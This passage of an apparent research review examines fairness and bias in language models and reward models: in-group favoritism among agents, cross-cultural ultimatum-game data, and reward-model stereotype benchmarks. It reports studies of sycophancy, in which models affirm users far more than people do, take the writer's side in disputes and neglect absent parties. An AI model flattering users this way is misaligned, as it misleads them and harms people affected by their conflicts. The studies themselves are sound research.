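The agents' experience affected favoritism more than the label did. Chen first let them play ten rounds, during which many groups began to favor their own members. This history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also affected how agents treated strangers. On GPT-4.1 mini, newcomers with the group's label gained about 3.5 points over newcomers with the other label, although neither had done anything yet.

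Chen replaced the history with scripts to find out what the agents had learned from it. When everyone in the script had divided points evenly, every OpenAI model showed between 0 and 1.6 points of favoritism. When the agent's own group had favored the other group, the agent did too. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group. The agents seem to copy a local norm rather than act on a fixed preference for insiders.

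GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided points evenly in live play, so they would have seemed impartial in a test without a history. When given a scripted history in which each group favored itself, they favored their own group by 5.6 and 5.7 points, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders (3.2 points) much more than favoritism toward insiders (0.8 points). These effect sizes are not very stable, however. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

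Polite language about outsiders is poor evidence of equal treatment. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that instruction tuning makes models express less hostility toward other groups, but the tuned models it tested still gave less weight to a majority opinion when it came from an out-group. The experiment measured agreement and involved no exchange of money or points.

### Different societies, different norms

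In a project first reported in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on working together. These two features accounted for about two thirds of the variation between societies, while the players' own age, sex and wealth explained little. A second round of studies, published in 2010, found the link with markets again, including in the dictator game, where fear of rejection can't explain it, but fifteen societies are too few to show that markets cause fairness.

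Responders differed even more. The Machiguenga almost never rejected even low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected some offers of more than half, which Henrich and colleagues link to a custom that accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. A reward that always rises with the share offered would fit the results of most laboratory experiments, but among the Au it would favor offers that offend the receiver.

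All these players had a stake in the outcome, and most were not complete strangers to each other. A player knew that the other person came from the same community, but not who it was. The differences between societies may therefore partly reflect how close people feel to an anonymous member of their own community.

In *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden), the largest study of spectators, more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers they knew nothing about. In some cases luck had decided who earned the money, in others performance had, and in others redistribution was costly. Across the world, the source of the inequality affected people's decisions much more than the cost of reducing it. But views of what is fair varied by country. The meritocratic view, which accepts unequal pay for unequal performance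 but not for luck, was the most common in Western countries, while other views were more prominent elsewhere.

This supports a modest kind of transfer. A reward model trained in one country may correctly predict that the source of the money matters in another, but still be wrong about how much inequality people there will accept. Because the participants had none of their own money at stake, their answers describe what people think a third party should do, not how much a Norwegian or a Kenyan would give of their own money. Comparing a Norwegian spectator with a Machiguenga proposer would therefore confuse a difference in culture with a difference in role.

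### Models and nationality

The Machiguenga results matter more because models only partly adjust to the society they are advising. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 answers by three frontier models to personal dilemmas and compared them with survey values from ten countries. All three models changed their advice according to the country named in the prompt, but it was still generally more individualist than local values, most of all in Nigeria. In Japan, however, it was less individualist than the survey values, apparently because the models relied on an outdated stereotype. Changing the language does not fix this, since *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' verdicts and the moral values of native speakers.

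The recipient's nationality can also affect a model's choice. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a data set or a CV with only one of two people, one from the richer countries of the Global North and the other from the Global South. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80 percent and GPT-4o 75 percent. The two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so only 30 percent and 15 percent of the time.

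The three large models responded mostly to national income. They strongly favored people from poor countries, but had little or no preference for the Global South when the two countries were equally rich. This resembles Charness and Rabin's concern for the worst-off, applied to a stranger identified only by country. An earlier email experiment found the reverse among real academics, who were less likely to send a paywalled article to someone with a Nigerian or Pakistani name than to someone with a German one. Every model granted the request when only one person asked, so the preferences appeared only under scarcity. The large and small models differed in training as well as size, so the study doesn't establish why their choices differed.

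Some researchers have treated such preferences as a fixed set of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, to a model's choices between outcomes. It then used the curve to calculate how many lives in one country the model treats as worth one life in another. In GPT-4o's choices, American lives counted for much less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives for less than Pakistani ones, although the model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly.

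These exchange rates depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same choices in five settings: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and no task. The rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If one life in country A counted for two in country B in a news article, it might count for five in a video script. On subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people, every model leaned further toward the Global North with no task than its average across the five settings, so testing only without a task would give a skewed picture of all five models.

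### Reward models and the person in the prompt

The experiments above tested language models that choose or advise, and those choices depend on much more than a reward model. Fewer experiments test reward models directly, and most of those vary the person in the prompt in ways that have little to do with sharing.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a South African rater who asked how many countries use the death penalty and scored a direct answer at 85 and an evasive one at 30. A reward model scored the evasive answer 1.08 points higher than the direct one, which implies only a 25 percent chance that a rater would prefer the direct answer. The paper selected this case because of the disagreement, so the case shows that such disagreements occur but not how common they are.

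*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model called Beaver on questions designed to expose stereotypes. Beaver gave its highest score to the correct answer for 55 percent of the questions about Italians and 37.5 percent of those about Nigerians. The differences across all the groups were too large to be chance, but that doesn't establish that any particular two groups differ. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the person pictured predict the score a reward model gives in image generation.

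In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. The prompts made requests where this shouldn't matter, such as asking for cooking instructions. A reward model called Skywork scored the same response under both prompts in each pair. The score was higher under the white prompt 69 percent of the time and under the male prompt 74 percent of the time, by an average of about 0.24 points in each case.

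That lead is less damaging than it looks because Demir and colleagues' training method compares scores only within a prompt. A bonus for every response to the white prompt therefore cancels out.

Skywork gives somewhat higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt. Model responses written for a white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under that prompt than under the black one, while responses written for a black prompt scored only 0.15 points higher under the black prompt than under the white one. For male and female prompts, the figures were 0.38 and 0.09. A policy trained on these scores will therefore learn to tailor its answers to the group.

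A test of social distance should compare scores within each prompt. A tester could plot how the gap between the scores for "share the $75" and "keep it" shrinks as the other person changes from a sister to a colleague to a stranger on a train.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on Skywork's scores. Its answers became more helpful, and its yes-or-no decisions about people came to depend more on their race and gender. They tried four ways of making training treat the paired prompts alike. All four slowed the growth of this bias, but none prevented it.

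## Raters as interested parties, and how rating an AI changes the preferences recorded

The preferences people record in a data set also depend on what they have at stake. Suppose a driver scrapes a stranger's parked car when nobody is looking, and the repair will cost $200. A researcher could record acts by watching whether drivers in this situation leave a note with their phone number. She could record verdicts by asking people with nothing at stake what the driver ought to do. Or she could record ratings by letting the driver ask a chatbot for advice and noting which of two answers he prefers.

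The Bradley–Terry formula turns any of these into a reward. With invented percentages, the results might look like this:

| Data | Share favoring a note | Lead of "leave a note" over "drive off" |
|---|---|---|
| What drivers do | 30% | −0.8 |
| What uninvolved people think right | 95% | 2.9 |
| Which answer drivers prefer | 60% | 0.4 |

None of these leads is a mistake. A driver may believe he should leave a note, drive off anyway, and still prefer the chatbot that told him to go back. But if a developer mixed the data in equal parts, the result would be 62 percent in favor of a note, a figure that doesn't describe anyone in particular.

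The car's owner is an absent party. The outcome affects her, but she doesn't take part in the conversation or rate anything. Her $200 affects the data only to the extent that someone else cares about it.

### Choosing a drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, collected verdicts on what they call the challenge of the benign dictator, who acts in everyone's interest and has no stake of her own. Participants took the part of a manager who serves one drink to two guests. They saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and chose. In one example, every drink is the best choice under a different rule:

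| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Gap | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | Smallest gap (inequality aversion) |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 | Best result for the worse-off guest (maximin) |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 7 | Largest total (maxsum) |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 | Happiest single guest (maximax) |

Unlike divisions of a fixed ten dollars, these choices involve different totals, so they can distinguish a dislike of inequality from a concern for the worst-off. Gates and colleagues inferred the rules with a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Maximin described the choices best, with some support for maximizing the total and for inequality aversion. This is close to Charness and Rabin's model, in which people care about the total and the worst-off.

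Participants also applied maximin to a whole series of decisions instead of to each one. Serving one guest's favorite drink now and the other's later can leave both well off, even though one guest does badly in each round.

When Gates and colleagues told participants that they were themselves players in the task, the choices shifted toward the largest total. The wording of the question may also matter. Gates and colleagues asked what the manager should do because earlier research had found that the word "fair" can draw people toward equality and helping the needy, while broader questions make them weigh the benefit to the group as well.

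A reward fitted to these verdicts would handle drinks for strangers sensibly, but it would contain no information about sacrifice. The manager has no payoff of her own, so her choices can't be used to estimate w, the weight on other people's payoffs in the Charness–Rabin formula. We can learn from them how to balance one guest against another, but not whether the driver should give up $200. The task also leaves out need, merit and any history between the guests, all of which change what people think is fair.

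### Responders who believe they are training an AI

People act differently if they know that a machine will learn from them, even when they have something to lose. For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online as responders in the ultimatum game. Each played 24 rounds with $10 to split in each, half with an AI as the proposer and half with another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6.

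In the first experiment, 110 responders learned from the instructions that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. On every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. A control group of 103 people played the same game without hearing about any training. The responders who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3, than the control group did, and accepted the fairer ones about as often.

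These trainers may have been acting only in their own interest, since an AI that learned that low offers fail would make them better offers next time. To test this, the second experiment added a group who knew that the AI would make offers only to other people. The table converts the published test statistics into standard deviations for a rough comparison.

| Experiment and group | Trainers | Control group | Extra rejection of $1–$3 offers |
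|---|---|---|---|
| First, would meet the AI | 110 | 103 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Second, would meet the AI | 127 | 101 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Second, only others would meet it | 107 | 101 | 0.69 standard deviations |

Trainers who would not benefit from the AI's training rejected unfair offers as often as those who would. In the second experiment, both groups also rejected more $4 offers, an effect that did not appear in the first. Responders treated human and AI offers the same way, so the rejections meant to train the AI apparently affected human proposers too.

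Players sacrificed very little by rejecting an offer. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the player had earned in it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round came up and about 0.6 cents on average. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), WashU's press release about the later research, puts the cost of fairness at "a few bucks", which is far too high for these two experiments. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop teaching fairness if it became expensive.

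*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people gave up money to make an AI they were training fairer. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the press release. One addressed the objection that the webcam picture made people feel watched, which can change behavior by itself. The researchers removed the picture, and the trainers still gave up money, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, mentions another version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, and the results were much the same.

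Participants returned two or three days later for a second session, and the researchers told them explicitly that this time they were not training anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session, which took about five minutes, still rejected unfair offers at the higher rate. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit.

A developer who suspects that people behave differently while training an AI might also measure their ordinary behavior and correct for the difference. But if she recruits the same people for both tasks, their behavior in the first may carry over into the second, making the difference look too small.

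### A bias, or an instruction to the machine

Treiman and colleagues treat the shift mainly as a warning about bias, and it clearly does bias predictions of how people behave. In the Government Technology article, Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. People who knew they were training the car might drive with special care, and a car that copied them could be more dangerous among less careful drivers.

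On another reading, the trainers were showing the machine how they want proposers to behave. Their rejections would then resemble verdicts, with a small price attached. Which reading a developer adopts affects who ends up with the money. Suppose ordinary responders accept $2 out of $10 seventy percent of the time, trainers accept it sixty percent of the time, and both accept $4 ninety percent of the time. An AI proposer that simply maximizes its owner's earnings will compare these figures:

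| Data used | Expected earnings from offering $2 | Expected earnings from offering $4 | Offer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responders | 0.7 × $8 = $5.60 | 0.9 × $6 = $5.40 | $2 |
| Trainers | 0.6 × $8 = $4.80 | 0.9 × $6 = $5.40 | $4 |

When the AI trained on the trainers' choices plays ordinary responders, it offers them $4. On average, its owner earns $5.40 a game instead of $5.60, and the responders earn $3.60 instead of $1.40. The owner therefore has reason to call the data biased, but training on it benefits the strangers who receive the offers.

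The experiment with an AI that only others would meet supports the second reading, since those trainers had no selfish reason to reject unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) gave people a selfish reason to accept them. In three experiments, participants' choices trained an AI responder that would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. To make the most money, a participant who expected to make those proposals should accept a dollar now, which would teach the AI to accept a dollar later, when she could offer it one and keep nine. People rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. The rejections could equally be deliberate, since someone who had carefully decided that machines should not accept unfair offers would make the same choices.

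The persistence result counts against the second reading, because a person who rejects two dollars only to train a machine has no reason to keep doing so once the machine has stopped learning. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests in the press release that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without much thought for the future. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

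The 2023 experiments did not tell participants how the AI would use their choices. It might have been learning to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible or to leave the responder with as little as possible. Treiman and colleagues expect people to become more punitive if they think the AI is self-interested. The rejections therefore depend partly on each participant's guess about the algorithm, and a norm that shifts with such guesses would be a poor basis for a reward.

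Researchers could decide between the readings by asking a separate group of spectators which offers a responder should reject. If the trainers' rejections match the spectators' answers better than the control group's do, the training label has moved choices closer to what people think is right. If the trainers reject offers that the spectators would accept, as they perhaps did by rejecting more four-dollar offers, something other than the shared norm is influencing them.

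Raters of chatbot answers differ from these responders because they usually give up nothing by preferring the fair answer. A crowdworker who judges advice about somebody else's scraped car is almost a spectator. But when the driver himself rates the advice, his interests weigh against the fair answer.

### Advice about someone who isn't there

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the advice of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Across 11,587 prompts, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did.

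Cheng and colleagues' most direct evidence on absent parties comes from 2,000 posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose posts in which the vote had gone against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. The comparable human figure is zero only because of how the posts were chosen, and individual readers will sometimes have disagreed with the majority. Still, the readers had the same one-sided account as the models, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the models were so much more lenient.

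Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a post that readers condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, taking steps to improve matters or changing their own behavior.

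| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The changes are differences between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones. The reply's assessment of their conduct was enough to produce them. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply had a significant effect.

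The live chat is the most realistic experiment, and its effect on repair is the smallest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both groups talked to an AI, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Nobody checked who had been in the right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also measured only what participants intended to do, so it is unknown whether the other person ever got an apology.

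In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This was an earlier version of the paper and covered two of the experiments. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A user may therefore rate such an answer without knowing what it left out.

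An answer that supports the user may be right. The clearest sign of a wrong answer is that the model switches sides when the other party is the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term moral sycophancy for siding with the user in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on. If a model tells the driver that it was fine to leave and tells the car's owner that the driver behaved badly, we know without a survey of moral opinion that at least one answer is wrong.

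The same swap can test a reward model. A tester could write the story twice, once as the driver and once as the owner, and each time subtract the score for "you were in the wrong" from the score for "you were in the right". If the reward model judges the conflict consistently, one difference will be positive and the other negative. If both are positive, the model rewards agreement with whoever is writing.

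### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Users prefer flattering answers, so their ratings may have taught the models to flatter. *ELEPHANT* (2025) checked this using 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference data sets. The answers that raters preferred were more emotionally validating and more indirect in their language than the answers they rejected, but they were no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation without question. This difference matters to an absent party such as the car's owner, because agreeing that she had parked badly might cost her $200, while telling the user "That sounds really stressful" would cost her nothing.

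In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit designed to avoid counting deserved agreement as flattery. They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments matched those of the majority of human labelers on 92 percent of 299 test items. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

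| Data set | Who rated | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing answers on a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, sampled for diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

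*(Differences in percentage points.)*

The overall preference for agreement is small, and ties were the most common result in all three data sets. Much of that preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models.

The last column is less reassuring for absent parties. When a user makes a bad moral claim, such as that a scraped car is its owner's fault, the raters of Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin. Crowdworkers playing the part of a user favored it only slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. We would expect this order if a personal interest made people want agreement. High stakes also raised the gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered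 it from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers.

That is only suggestive, because the data sets also differ in their questions, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters. The study reports results for any group of claims with more than 100 comparisons, so the 23.4 may be based on fairly few, and not every claim in the group concerns a quarrel. Someone could test the explanation by giving the same pairs of answers to the user who asked, a crowdworker playing that user and a spectator.

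A small preference in the data can also become a larger one in the trained model. Excluding ties, the preferred answer in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time, a lead of 0.35 points. If two answers differed only in agreement and the base model gave each equally often, a policy trained with β at 3 would choose the agreeable answer 74 percent of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels without training a model on them, so the 74 percent figure is calculated rather than observed.

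Training experiments suggest that sycophancy has other sources as well. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Their measure of social sycophancy averages how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's assumptions.

| Model | Base model | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
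|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage. Across this and two other benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The developers who chose the examples therefore seem more responsible than the raters, at least for these models. But if some of the example answers came from older models that had learned from ratings, the ratings may have had an indirect influence.

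Sycophancy can also enter when a language model does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for them. The instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", though nobody had asked for this. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each value twice, once with instructions that emphasized the value and once with instructions that favored its opposite. Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to favor its opposite. The difference was modest, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped.

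The largest effect in the study came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, without any training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, including 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. A chatbot with a memory has a similar profile of the driver, but its only information about the woman whose car he scraped is what he chooses to type.

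### People who never rate anything

The large effect that Cheng and colleagues found is consistent with the small one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, because the first study measured the effects of flattering answers and the second measured how much raters favor them. Together, the studies suggest that removing the bias toward flattery from the ratings would help absent parties only a little if the flattery also comes from example answers, grading instructions and user profiles. Even if a reward model scored the driver's conduct correctly, the chatbot's other training could still incline it to take his side.

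Even if flattery didn't affect drivers' ratings, those ratings would leave out the judgment of the car's owner. Suppose the driver rates advice purely by its consequences, with a weight w on the owner's payoff and 1 − w on his own. Leaving a note moves $200 from him to her, so he prefers that advice only if w is above one half. With a million ratings from drivers, a developer could estimate their average w very precisely, but the owner would still count only as much as drivers think she should. Ratings from spectators would add the judgment of people with no money at stake, and a rating from the owner would add that of the person who loses $200 if the driver leaves no note.

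These omissions don't even out just because people who are absent from one conversation are users in another. The car's owner can complain to a chatbot about the driver, but a preference comparison covers two answers to the same prompt, so her ratings affect what the model tells people in her position and have little effect on what it tells drivers. If the owner and the driver both get the answer they like, each becomes surer of being right and, on Cheng and colleagues' evidence, less willing to make peace. If the owner never uses a chatbot, the only advice anyone receives about her car is the advice the driver preferred.

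## How existing reward models score statements about fairness

A reward model may score fair conduct highly even if drivers' ratings leave out the car's owner, because it also draws on what its base model learned from human writing. Researchers can check this by comparing reward models' scores for statements about fairness, but they use "fair" to mean two different things.

Fairness can mean fairness between people, such as whether the driver pays the $200, or a model's equal treatment of demographic groups, such as whether a chatbot gives men and women equally good advice. A chatbot that told every driver to leave without a note would treat the groups equally but still be unfair to the owners of the cars they damaged.

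Much of the work on reward models is about equal treatment. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as fair if it gives every group the same average score for work of the same quality. The groups are researchers in eight fields, from physics to quantitative finance. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given paper title, and the reward models scored the paper's real abstract. All eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to different fields.

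This may matter less than it seems, because a lower score for every economics abstract would cancel out in training, like Skywork's bonus for responses to the white prompts. Song and colleagues also measure unfairness by dividing the largest gap between fields by the average score. Adding 100 points to every score, which changes nothing in training, would make a very unfair model look almost perfectly fair on this measure.

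*Reward Model Perspectives* examines whose opinions get high scores. It compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans and found that the models ranked the groups similarly, most closely matching Southerners and people with less formal education. Telling a model whose opinions to represent made almost no difference. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) uses a third meaning of fairness. It treats reward scores as a resource that training should allocate fairly, and it distinguishes this from social bias.

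*Fair Like Us* (2026) tested language models, not reward models, by asking them whether particular allocations between people were fair. The answers could depend heavily on the prompt. Phi-4 labeled every allocation of one type fair by default, but only 3 percent of them when the prompt described a selfish persona.

### Turning moral judgments into preference pairs

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured both kinds of fairness in reward models. They ran 27 models and analyzed five leading ones in depth. They had to convert sentences from moral data sets into pairs of responses to a prompt, because these data sets usually label single sentences as right or wrong.

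For fairness between people, they used the justice part of ETHICS, a data set that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Some items are reasons for treating someone differently from usual. For example, a man who normally drives his neighbor to work might say that he didn't today because she was on vacation, which is reasonable, or because she was wearing green, which isn't. Other items are claims about what someone deserves.

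Ghazaryan and Dönmez put the question "Is the following statement reasonable to say?" in the prompt and used the two statements in each pair as the competing responses. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the reasonable statement the higher score. The five models got between 83.5 and 90.5 percent of pairs right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The models did even better on Moral Stories, at 88 to 95 percent. Each pair in this data set describes two ways of acting in the same situation, one of which breaks a social norm. The prompt didn't state the norm, so the models had to rely on their training. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one or uses his partner's.

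However, the responses also included the consequences. When Jerry buys a toothbrush, a coworker compliments him on his shiny teeth. When he uses his partner's, she ends the relationship and throws him out. A reward model that simply favored happy endings would get this pair right without knowing any norms about sharing toothbrushes. A dictator game has no such happy ending for the person who behaves well, who ends up with less money and no praise.

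The justice items avoid that problem, but they are easy in another way. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they discarded items on which their annotators disagreed. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and they judged whether an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make the claim. A high score therefore shows that a reward model agrees with these annotators on uncontroversial cases, but not whether it would capture a division of opinion, such as the one among responders to an (8, 2) offer, 45 percent of whom rejected it when the proposer could have split the money equally.

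Accuracy also doesn't measure how much higher the reasonable statement scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 3. But if the base model was equally likely to choose either statement and β is 3, a lead of 0.1 makes the trained policy only 1.35 times as likely to choose the reasonable one, while a lead of 3 makes it about 8,000 times as likely.

### Avoiding some stereotypes and not others

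Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet to test whether reward models treat groups equally. Each StereoSet item pairs a sentence with several possible continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally" and the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen". The table shows their results converted to the percentage of pairs in which the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher. RewardBench is a standard benchmark for reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety.

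| Reward model | RewardBench score | All pairs | Race | Religion | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% | 56% | 56% | 39% | 37% |
| Skywork 8B | 92.8 | 49% | 57% | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.5 | 46% | 54% | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 59% | 67% | 67% | 52% | 48% |
| Eurus 7B | 83.2 | 45% | 50% | 58% | 40% | 36% |

Skywork's overall figure of 49 percent is close to neutral only because its tendency to avoid stereotypes about race and religion offsets its tendency to favor those about gender and profession. The religion figures are based on just 78 pairs, and only InternLM2's is clearly different from 50 percent.

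InternLM2 looks the least biased, but when a stereotypical continuation was paired with an irrelevant one, such as "The knee was bruised", it scored the irrelevant sentence higher 56 percent of the time. The other four models did so in only 5 to 13 percent of pairs. A policy trained on InternLM2's scores might learn to avoid stereotypes by writing irrelevant text.

A good result on one test of gender bias doesn't guarantee a good result on another. ArmoRM favored gender stereotypes more than the other four models on StereoSet, but it was almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job.

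A developer choosing a reward model would probably look first at RewardBench. Across the 24 models with published results, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on ETHICS, Moral Stories and a set of safety questions. Their correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender, though the gender result could be chance.

Eleven of the 24 models were policies that Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored through their implicit rewards. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.48, which could also be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion rose to about 0.7 in this group, but across all 24 models they came mostly from differences between families of base models. Within a family, models with higher RewardBench scores didn't tend to avoid more racial or religious stereotypes.

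### From 39 to 99.6 percent with a new prompt

INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score but did worse than chance on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which contains descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. On properly matched pairs of short descriptions, it gave the acceptable action the higher score only 39.4 percent of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt but not the descriptions, its accuracy rose to 99.6 percent.

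The original prompt was "Is the following action morally acceptable", and the response was a description of the action. Neither description is a good response to a yes-or-no question, so the model's scores may not reflect which action is acceptable. The new prompt asked for a first-person description of a morally acceptable action, so only the description of the acceptable action is a good answer.

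All five models scored at least 95.9 percent with the new prompt, and their ranking changed. INF-ORM-70B went from last to first, while InternLM2 went from first to fourth. A developer who used only the original prompt might have rejected INF-ORM-70B for poor moral judgment, when the problem was the prompt.

The justice test has the same awkward format, a yes-or-no question followed by a statement, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't try a new prompt for it. The scores of 83.5 to 90.5 percent may therefore be too low. Good results can also depend on the wording. When the StereoSet prompt included an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 scored the irrelevant sentence higher in only about 13 percent of pairs, but its figure for avoiding stereotypes fell from 59 to 45 percent. Because a score reflects both the reward model and the prompt, testers should use several prompts, including some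 that resemble what users write.

The commonsense data also include long Reddit posts, which are closer to the way people describe their own conflicts. Even with the new prompt, the models scored an acceptable post above an unacceptable one only 58 to 66 percent of the time on the standard test set, and 51 to 55 percent on a harder set. Near-perfect accuracy on one-sentence cases evidently doesn't carry over to a messy story with several people in it. This doesn't prove that the models misjudge the conduct, because length, style and irrelevant detail probably affect the scores.

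### What the base model contributes

The differences between model families on StereoSet fit Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. Their contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" came from a single question, so they extended the test to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world in one word and half for the worst. They then looked at how ten reward models ranked words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text.

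One dictionary lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, about four were communion words and two were agency words.

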